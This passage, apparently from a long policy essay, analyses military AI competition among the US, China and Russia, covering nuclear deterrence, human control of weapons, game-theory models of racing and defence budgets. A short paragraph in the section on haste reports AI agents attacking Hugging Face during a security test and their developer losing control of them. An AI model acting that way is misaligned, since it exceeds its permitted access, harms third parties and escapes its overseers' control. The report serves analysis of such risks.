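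In its arms control white paper of November 2025, the Chinese government says that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to the Arms Control Association. It also promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum national security requires and never to use them first. But if that minimum depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, it has to rise whenever the attacker gets better at destroying them. If China wanted 100 warheads to survive and expected to keep one in three, it would need 300. If better American tracking cut that to one in six, it would need 600, and could still call this a minimum.

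### Human control and its limits

China's official position is that people must stay in control of military AI. In a paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, China asked states to be "prudent and responsible" and said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", with people able to suspend them at any time. It also warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage the global strategic balance. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi said in a speech to a conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and he opposed stretching the idea of national security at other countries' expense.

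These statements commit China to little. Saalman notes that the November 2025 white paper returned to the phrase "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones, and that China has never clearly defined human control. China also did not join the 2023 and 2024 declarations from a series of international summits on responsible military AI, although the 2024 declaration stressed human control over nuclear use. Distrust of a process led by Western states may explain this better than any plan to automate a launch, but the texts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

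The same principle has become more prominent within the armed forces. Jaehwan Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, found 45 articles in the military's newspaper that reserved the final decision for the commander in 2018, and 153 in 2025. But Xi has been removing many of those commanders. Only he and one other member remain from the Central Military Commission he appointed in 2022, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that summarized Lim's study. Lim thinks the purges could also spoil the data that military AI relies on, because officers who fear punishment may exaggerate how ready their units are. The newspaper often discusses bad data but almost never connects it with the purges.

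### What military journals can tell outsiders

An article by an officer at a military academy is evidence of what one specialist thinks and what an editor was willing to print. It may reflect an internal debate or a bid for research money, and it may never reach anyone who commands missiles. The 90-second claim, for example, comes from an institute close to the leadership, but no official Chinese statement supports it. More than 100 studies make it very likely that the fear is widespread among people who write on the subject, but they cannot show how much weight Xi gives it.

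Chinese specialists also rely heavily on American sources. Saalman finds that their papers review US systems and Western reports at length, so a foreign analyst may mistake a claim that began in an American journal for independent Chinese intelligence. Claims can pass back and forth more than once, as when Americans cite Chinese alarm as proof that the US programme works.

Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who drew on more than 200 interviews and many documents for a book on Chinese strategy, defends the use of such material. She says in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that an army has to teach its officers, and a state that wants to deter has to reveal some of what it can do. She also accepts that open sources will never reveal China's war plans, the exact performance of its weapons or what its leaders were thinking. The need to deter is also a reason for caution about these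 sources, since a government may publish a capability to impress a rival or a worry to embarrass one.

### Why Russia competes from behind

Russia lags well behind both China and the United States in chips and frontier models, and Western export controls have cut it off from legal supplies of the best chips since 2022. It competes anyway because its leaders think depending on a rival's technology would be worse than competing and doing poorly. In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Together, these remarks sound more like the worry of a president who expected another country to lead than the declaration of ambition that Western writers often take from the first one.

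At a Moscow conference in November 2025, Putin again stressed sovereignty, saying that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI and calling for a national effort to build its own models. Russia's AI strategy, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, has broad economic aims and offers little insight into the country's military plans. Putin has been more willing to discuss nuclear risk. According to Clubic, he, Trump and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing that risk at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. However, Russia has not joined the American and Chinese pledge on human control of nuclear decisions.

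The war in Ukraine gives Russia combat experience that money and chips cannot easily replace. Its engineers can put a new guidance system on a drone, see how it handles jamming and change it within weeks. Human pilots at first steered the Lancet attack drone to its target, but American officials cited in The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) say it now has some ability to select targets by itself. Software for selecting targets can be small enough to run on a cheap chip. Russia's earlier plans fared worse. In 2014 its planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, but an uncrewed armoured vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. Ukraine is also learning from the war, so this experience does not put Russia ahead.

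Cyber operations are another field where a poorer state can compete, because they depend more on skilled people than on factories. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for cutting power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, for the NotPetya malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, and for disabling thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began in 2022. Moscow denies such charges, and cyber operations appeal to it partly because responsibility is hard to prove. Its 2016 doctrine on information security presents Russia as the target of foreign intelligence services that use information to destabilize it, much as Chen does for China. Russia may lose its advantage in cyber operations if American AI models become the best tools for finding software flaws.

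### Nuclear insurance against American technology

Russia's main protection against a technological gap is still its nuclear arsenal. On 1 March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as an answer to American missile defences, which he traced to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Two of the weapons use nuclear reactors to travel very long distances. Burevestnik is a cruise missile designed to fly low for thousands of kilometres and approach from a direction that defenders are not watching. Poseidon is a very large torpedo that a submarine would release to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, designed to pass on a launch order if the leadership was dead, out of a similar fear of being unable to retaliate.

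In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces, reported that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Days later Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon under nuclear power. No independent observer has confirmed the full performance of either weapon. American officials linked Burevestnik to a 2019 explosion that killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists.

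If 100 Russian warheads survived an American first strike and defences stopped 80% of them, 20 would arrive. If AI helped the attacker find more launchers and only 50 warheads survived, the same defences would let 10 through. Ten torpedoes that no defence could stop would make up the difference. But they would also have to survive the first strike, and an attacker can find a submarine in port or a launcher on land just as it can find other targets. The new weapons are therefore a better answer to missile defence than to AI that finds targets.

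Russia's need for these weapons is also doubtful. It has about 1,800 deployed warheads, and the United States has only a few dozen interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. Putin may be preparing for a much larger American defence in the future, or he may value the attention Russia gets for having weapons that no other country has. They do little harm to crisis stability, because a missile that takes 15 hours to arrive is useless for a surprise attack on silos and so gives the other side little reason to fire first. They are worse for arms-race stability, because American planners now have to look for threats from new directions and no treaty limits the number Russia can build.

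Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, is another form of insurance. It allows a nuclear response to an attack on important state or military facilities if the damage would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. The doctrine does not require the attacker to use explosives, so a cyber operation against the command system might qualify. If Russia doubts that its networks could withstand such an operation, it has reason to keep the threat vague.

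China reacts to American AI faster than Russia does. Chinese planners compare their progress with the most advanced American AI, so each new US model or chip rule can change what they think they need. Russia was already developing its new nuclear weapons before the current generation of AI existed, and would probably keep them even if American AI stopped advancing. A credible American promise not to use AI to hunt for nuclear missiles might therefore reassure China more than Russia, whose main complaint since 2002 has been about missile defence.

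## The case that the race itself is the danger

Many arms-control advocates and AI safety researchers, along with the heads of some AI companies, think the competition endangers every side, including the one in the lead, by making accidents and wars more likely. They can hold this view without believing that China and Russia have good intentions. Governments in Washington, Beijing and Moscow mostly fear falling behind.

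*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, poses three dangers to the United States: a rival could overtake it, the competition could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. Strategists know the first two dangers from earlier arms races, but the third is new and would harm the winner as much as the loser.

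### Haste, fear and lost time

A state in a hurry may skip tests. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

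AI developers face a similar choice between speed and care. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if racing doubles the pace of development, a model that would have led the field for a year leads it for six months, and researchers have half as long to study it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and may soon need them as assistants. The paper accepts that better models help, but notes that much safety work consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. It adds that even a perfectly obedient AI would not rule out a preventive war or misuse by its owner.

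Current models already break rules. Rendall and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. The incident shows that a leading company can lose control of its agents during a test, but it does not show that competition was the cause.

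The race could also do harm by making governments fear each other's AI. AI capability is harder for spies to assess than a missile arsenal, because it is hard to count and the tests for it are unreliable. Two governments could each expect to win the same war, or one could attack before AI made its rival too strong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would launch such an attack soon, because most policymakers probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, and because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

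Third, the race leaves less time for diplomacy. Legislators and diplomats can take years to agree on rules, and a new generation of AI may arrive before they finish. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association notes a growing consensus that machines must not replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. But the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to put that principle into practice. Racing also encourages secrecy, which leaves negotiators and the public with less information.

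### Two games with different answers

Whether a state should race depends on what it expects to gain. The assumptions are easier to see in a simple game where two states each choose to race or show restraint. The table gives one state's payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

| Game | This state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
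| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Shared disaster | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Shared disaster | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 points by racing instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

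Now suppose that a state racing alone has an even chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. Neither state then has a reason to break away if it expects the other to hold back, so joint restraint is an equilibrium. The same is true for any chance of disaster above 25 per cent.

Joint racing is an equilibrium in the second game too, so each state has to judge what the other will do. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent expects 2.1 from restraint and 1.7 from racing, so it should hold back. At 30 per cent it expects 0.9 from restraint and 1.3 from racing, so it should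 race.

Much of the disagreement with those who want to stay ahead is therefore about which game-theory model fits the competition. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat, treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Even if they accepted the risk of disaster, they could still favour racing if they thought the chance of Chinese restraint was well below one half. Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous would counter the prisoner's dilemma argument but not the argument based on doubts about Chinese restraint.

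Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive a game of trust differently. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because racing still does as well as restraint if the rival restrains and better if the rival races. Their case for restraint depends on the last step, where they raise the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They caution against putting much weight on the exact figures.

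They also argue that a state can change its rival's choice. If Washington races, Beijing has more reason to think it must race too, so believing that China will race can help cause it to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a full race has begun, and would try to prevent one through cooperation and perhaps threats of sabotage. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is. This only partly answers their main opponents, many of whom believe that China is already committed to racing.

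Nuclear weapons also affect the second game. A state with a secure second strike loses less if it holds back while its rival races, because even a rival with better AI cannot attack it without risking destruction. If that protection raised the state's payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 1, restraint would do at least as well as racing whatever the rival did, and the state would not need to trust anyone. AI that could find hidden missiles would remove the protection and make trust necessary again.

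### How knowing more can make a race riskier

The two games give each player only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models competitors who each decide how much safety to give up. These competitors are teams trying to build the first powerful AI, but the reasoning applies equally to states.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the winner succeeds, a loser gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as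 a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival could drop every precaution and score 1.4. To match that score, it must cut its own safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.5, making capabilities public would reduce the risk, because the stronger team would know it could take every precaution without falling behind.

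The next table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2. Each figure is the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability, because none can tell whether cutting corners would help. Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge because a close race is then enough to make the winner reckless. When each team knows only its own capability, a winner is reckless only if it is weak, and its rival must have been weaker still. This order can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little. Less enmity reduces the risk in every case, while more competitors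 usually raise it.

The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and for checking whether the result holds under different assumptions. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and because the teams in the model choose only once, with no chance to negotiate or change course.

### Luck, laggards and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues change the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their two-state model adds a measure of decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions, losing is worth nothing, and one state cuts its safety level to 0.9. At a decisiveness of 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to only 52.5 per cent, and its expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.47 after allowing for the extra risk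 of disaster. At a decisiveness of 10, its chance of winning rises to 73 per cent and its expected payoff rises to 0.66, so it benefits from reducing safety.

More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous. In one set of results, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit when rivals learn they are far apart outweighs the danger when they learn they are close. Information about a rival's AI would then do most harm when developers know exactly what to build and a small lead settles the outcome.

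Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller. The United States spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with its first test despite Teller's fear.

False information can also speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built long-range missiles quickly. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the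 missile case only shows how fast the United States built, without showing how many precautions it dropped.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state repeatedly decides whether to use a risky technology now or study it further, learning more as it waits. In the model, a state somewhat behind a bitter rival can be more dangerous than one that has drawn level, because it can still win but only by cutting corners. A state far behind usually gives up. If this is right, a small American lead over a hostile China could be riskier than parity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public knowledge, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position.

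Safety research can also increase the danger in this model, because states may respond to a somewhat safer technology by using a more powerful version of it. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the danger. The model still weakens the argument that a state can race safely if it also spends more on safety research.

Secrecy looks worse when rivals compete repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely only when the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A state that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is still holding back, so information that tempts a state to cut corners in a single contest can support restraint in a long one. *Cooperating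 against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for a gap between what AI firms have built and what they have released, so each firm sees its rivals' progress late.

### How bad a disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when pausing the development of superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. It assumes that a state that races has a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes full precautions. The paper finds that both states pause if their leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If their leaders fear losing more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, either each state would pause if it trusted the other, or the state ahead pauses while the one behind keeps racing.

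A rough calculation shows that the case for joint restraint depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose two equal states are in a contest where winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. If one races alone, it wins unless disaster strikes. At a 15 per cent risk, joint restraint holds only if a disaster would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. At 5 per cent, it would have to be more than 9 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues defend their figure with surveys of AI researchers, but they say that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. Their higher figure also covers other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control.

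They argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, and cite open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium and commissioned polling on the subject. The model, though, depends on how governments see the danger. Trump has dismissed it, and his views affect American policy more directly than a poll does.

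An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both think AI is unsafe but race anyway. Both face the risk of extinction, but only one can win the prize, and each fears defeat more than disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race between two identical states that learn about safety at a fixed rate, which neither can raise by spending more. If leaders do fear defeat more than catastrophe, warnings about the risk will not persuade them to stop unless they also have reason to think that restraint would not lead to defeat.

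### Can a lead pay for caution?

Those who see a lead as a safety margin have a good answer to part of this argument. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use part of the lead to make AI safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. With public knowledge and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead until the lead is large enough for full precautions, so a larger lead means less risk.

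Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. An American monopoly could also help a future American dictator. Most importantly, Washington would have to use its lead to make AI safer, and they see little sign that the Trump administration intends to. The model leaves out this problem because its leader always slows down when doing so is in its interest. Hegseth's preference for speed over alignment suggests that a real leader may not slow down.

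They see safety research as a better investment, partly because a country can share its results without giving up its lead. No government wants its rival to lose control of a powerful AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing a method for controlling AI could help in the same way, though Stafford and colleagues warn that it could encourage the other side to use more dangerous systems.

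### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 leading technologists warned in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* that developers "could be close to automating AI research", and that the resulting systems might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control", as Arms Control Today quotes them.

Dario Amodei discussed the race in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both men want to slow the race, but they have also argued that democratic countries should develop AGI before authoritarian ones.

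The usual reply to calls for restraint is that a country that holds back alone hands the lead to a rival. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, answered that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, the organisation pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

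This is a sound objection to stopping alone. In both games above, a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. But most people who want a slower pace are asking for joint restraint, or for steps that would set a leader back only slightly. Letting evaluators into a company may delay a model by weeks, which matters only if a rival is weeks behind. Joint restraint is harder because each side would need a way to check on the other.

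Kimball's proposals avoid much of the objection because they limit how states use AI rather than how fast they develop it. He wants the major nuclear powers to commit to human control over nuclear use and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. The United States could adopt the first two measures without giving up any of its lead in AI. The third would be harder for a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike.

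## Is it an arms race? The sceptics' case and the record

Some analysts doubt that an arms race is under way, though people who want the United States to keep its lead, China or Russia to catch up, or everyone to slow down mostly agree that it is. The sceptics accept that governments compete over military AI, but question whether each builds it mainly because the others do. They also think that talk of an arms race can push leaders into unnecessary risks.

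### A technology nobody can count

"There is no AI arms race," the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). One of his reasons is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. It has uses in most parts of an economy, which makes it more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Nobody can count AI systems the way British admirals counted German battleships. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, makes the same comparison in The Indian Express: "we don't talk about an electricity arms race".

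Scharre's other reason is the level of military spending on AI. He uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race is abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 20 to 25 per cent. Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions of rivalry and comparable strength, but that AI clearly failed the spending test. Bloomberg Government had estimated US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Private companies invested far more, but mostly not in weapons.

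He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, but still feared that armed forces would field AI before testing it properly. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under time pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the missed tests on a funding deadline, so a military can skip tests even when it isn't racing a foreign rival.

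Most scholars agree with Scharre about the name. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, but accept that it could include an arms race in military AI, which is a large exception. Steel also had uses throughout the economy, and Britain and Germany still raced to build steel battleships.

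The spending test is also imperfect, because rapid growth in spending on both sides is good evidence of a race but slow growth does not rule one out. *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (Craig and Valeriano, 2016) separates races for more weapons from races for better ones, and notes that better weapons can sometimes cost less. New software can change what an existing drone does without adding much to a budget.

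### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that people who race to be the first to invent a technology misunderstand how it makes a country powerful. He says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users". A general-purpose technology has potential users in nearly every industry, so the country that spreads it most widely gains most, even if another country invented it.

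His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, applies this idea to past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools from one industry to another. Japan's strength in consumer electronics in the 1980s did not let it overtake the United States either. Scharre's figures also show the value of adopting technology early. Between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late.

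According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding finds that China is good at making headlines with breakthroughs but much worse at spreading technology than most accounts assume. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he applies the argument to AI and emphasizes implementation over innovation. If he is right, an impressive Chinese model is weak evidence of how powerful China will become.

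Perry World House similarly argues that armed forces gain an advantage more often by working a technology into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it. They also absorb technology slowly, so how fast companies improve AI matters less than how fast soldiers learn to use it. Suppose one country builds a new model six months before its rival, but its army takes five years to put such a model into service and the rival's army takes three. The rival will have its own in service 18 months earlier.

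If this is right, the pressure to have the most advanced models is at least partly misplaced. A government that accepted this would worry less about being first with each model and more about training engineers, testing equipment and reforming the way it buys weapons. It would also have less reason to skip safety tests to save a month.

The diffusion argument does not rule out competition. Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days and China's AI Plus programme are attempts to spread AI faster, so the two governments may compete over adoption instead. Ding's evidence also concerns economic growth over decades, whereas some military technologies matter long before they spread. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs in 1945. An AI system that could reliably find missile submarines would matter as soon as it worked, even if only a few dozen officers knew how to use it.

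### Richardson's equation

Whether or not "arms race" is the right name, it matters how strongly rivals react to one another. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson made one of the first attempts to describe this mathematically. His equation for one of two rival states is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here *x* is the state's own level of arms and *y* is its rival's. The left side is how fast the state's arms are growing. The number *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, *a* measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's level. For military AI, *g* would include lessons from other wars, corporate lobbying and the replacement of old equipment. The rival has a similar equation.

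If *a* is 1 and *g* is 10 for both states, and neither reacts to the other (*k* is 0), each settles at 10. If *k* is 0.5, each settles at 20, where the pressure from the rival's arms (0.5 × 20 = 10) plus the state's own reasons for arming (10) equals the restraint from cost (20). Half of each arsenal is then due to the rivalry. If both states start at 10 and adjust once a year, they rise to 15, 17.5 and then 18.75, with smaller steps each time.

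If *k* is 1.2, the reaction is stronger than the drag and the states never settle at any level. Starting from 10 again, each goes to 22, then about 36, then about 54, in ever larger steps. Real states would run out of money or change their policies, so the model only shows which way they are heading. Rivalry can still be very expensive just below the threshold. At a *k* of 0.9, each state settles at 100, ten times what it would have built for its own reasons.

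A runaway race also needs both sides to react to each other. With *a* at 1 on both sides, the race runs away only when the product of the two *k* values is more than 1. If China's *k* were 1.2 and America's were 0, the United States would stay at 10 and China would settle at 22. Judging whether the race could run away therefore requires evidence of how much of the American programme is a response to China, as well as evidence that China fears American AI.

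### What the three camps spend

Scharre's figure for American spending is badly out of date. In April 2026 the Department of War asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October, and said this was 42 per cent more than its funding at the time. The request's main items related to AI, autonomous weapons and cyber forces are below, with nuclear weapons for comparison.

| Item | Request ($ billion) | Share of $1.5 trillion |
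|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and delivery systems | 71.4 | 4.8% |
| AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | 3.9% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 3.6% |
| Defences against drones | 20.6 | 1.4% |
| Cyber | 20.5 | 1.4% |

The nuclear figure, 15 per cent above the previous year's request, is from Liang (2026), *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. The others are from MeriTalk, a website that covers government technology. Together, drones and the defences against them would cost more than the Pentagon's nuclear weapons. Two senior defence officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the spending would be the department's largest investment in these technologies so far.

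How fast spending on AI has grown depends on what one counts. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, $46 billion of the $58.5 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" of computing infrastructure, to be built over several years, and $6.8 billion is for putting AI into weapons, systems and daily work. DefenseScoop found a $29.5 billion plan under the same name, mostly for secure data centres and supercomputers, that may be part of the larger sum. If the whole $58.5 billion is compared with the $5 billion of 2020, spending has grown by more than 40 per cent a year, far above Wallace's threshold. If only the $6.8 billion counts, it has grown by about 4.5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, which Wallace would call normal. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the 2020 estimate covered only research and development.

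Drones give a clearer picture. The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its previous budget and $54 billion a year later for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a fourfold increase. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* reports a much larger jump because it compares the new request with the previous year's request for the group alone, a small Pentagon office. The new request covers programmes across all the armed services, so much of that jump may come from putting them under one heading, and the $13 billion is a better starting point.

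However, about $350 billion of the requested total depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and the Pentagon would revise its plans if Congress rejected it, according to MeriTalk. Without that money, the rise would be about 9 per cent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. The bill will need Democratic votes if Congress has not passed it by January, when the Democrats take over both houses.

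The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the regular defence bill, allots $6.2 billion to drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its total the largest of its kind in American history after inflation, but adds that this is only 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

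China publishes no military AI budget, so the best public evidence comes from contracts. In October 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, examined 343 purchases of AI equipment by the Chinese armed forces and estimated that they spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state arms makers. The estimate is now five years old, and it is a minimum because the most secret contracts never appear in public notices. Some researchers quoted in The Indian Express think China spends about as much as the United States. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, more than Wallace's normal rate but less than the rate he expected in a race.

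Evidence on Russia is even thinner. It has put money into drones and autonomy, but analysts have no reliable total. SIPRI estimates that Russia's whole military budget rose by 38 per cent in 2024. That increase easily passes Wallace's numerical test, but one cannot tell from the figure alone that the reason was the war in Ukraine.

European spending on military AI is spread across national budgets, and there is no agreed total. In 2025 Britain announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would use AI to link sensors and weapons. The European Union's defence research fund, worth about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, reserves 4 to 8 per cent for disruptive technologies of all kinds. That is at most about €640 million over seven years, little more than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's one-year request for autonomous systems.

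Scharre's claim that spending is too small for an arms race no longer holds for American plans, at least for drones. But Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, and nobody outside the Chinese government has the figures to show whether China's AI spending has grown similarly.

### Do cyber forces follow their rivals?

Cyber forces have a longer record than military AI. US Cyber Command became fully operational in 2010. China combined its cyber, space and electronic warfare units into a single force at the end of 2015, and Russia's defence minister announced "information operations" troops in 2017. These dates are consistent with a race, but also with the slow spread of an idea that every modern army would have adopted eventually.

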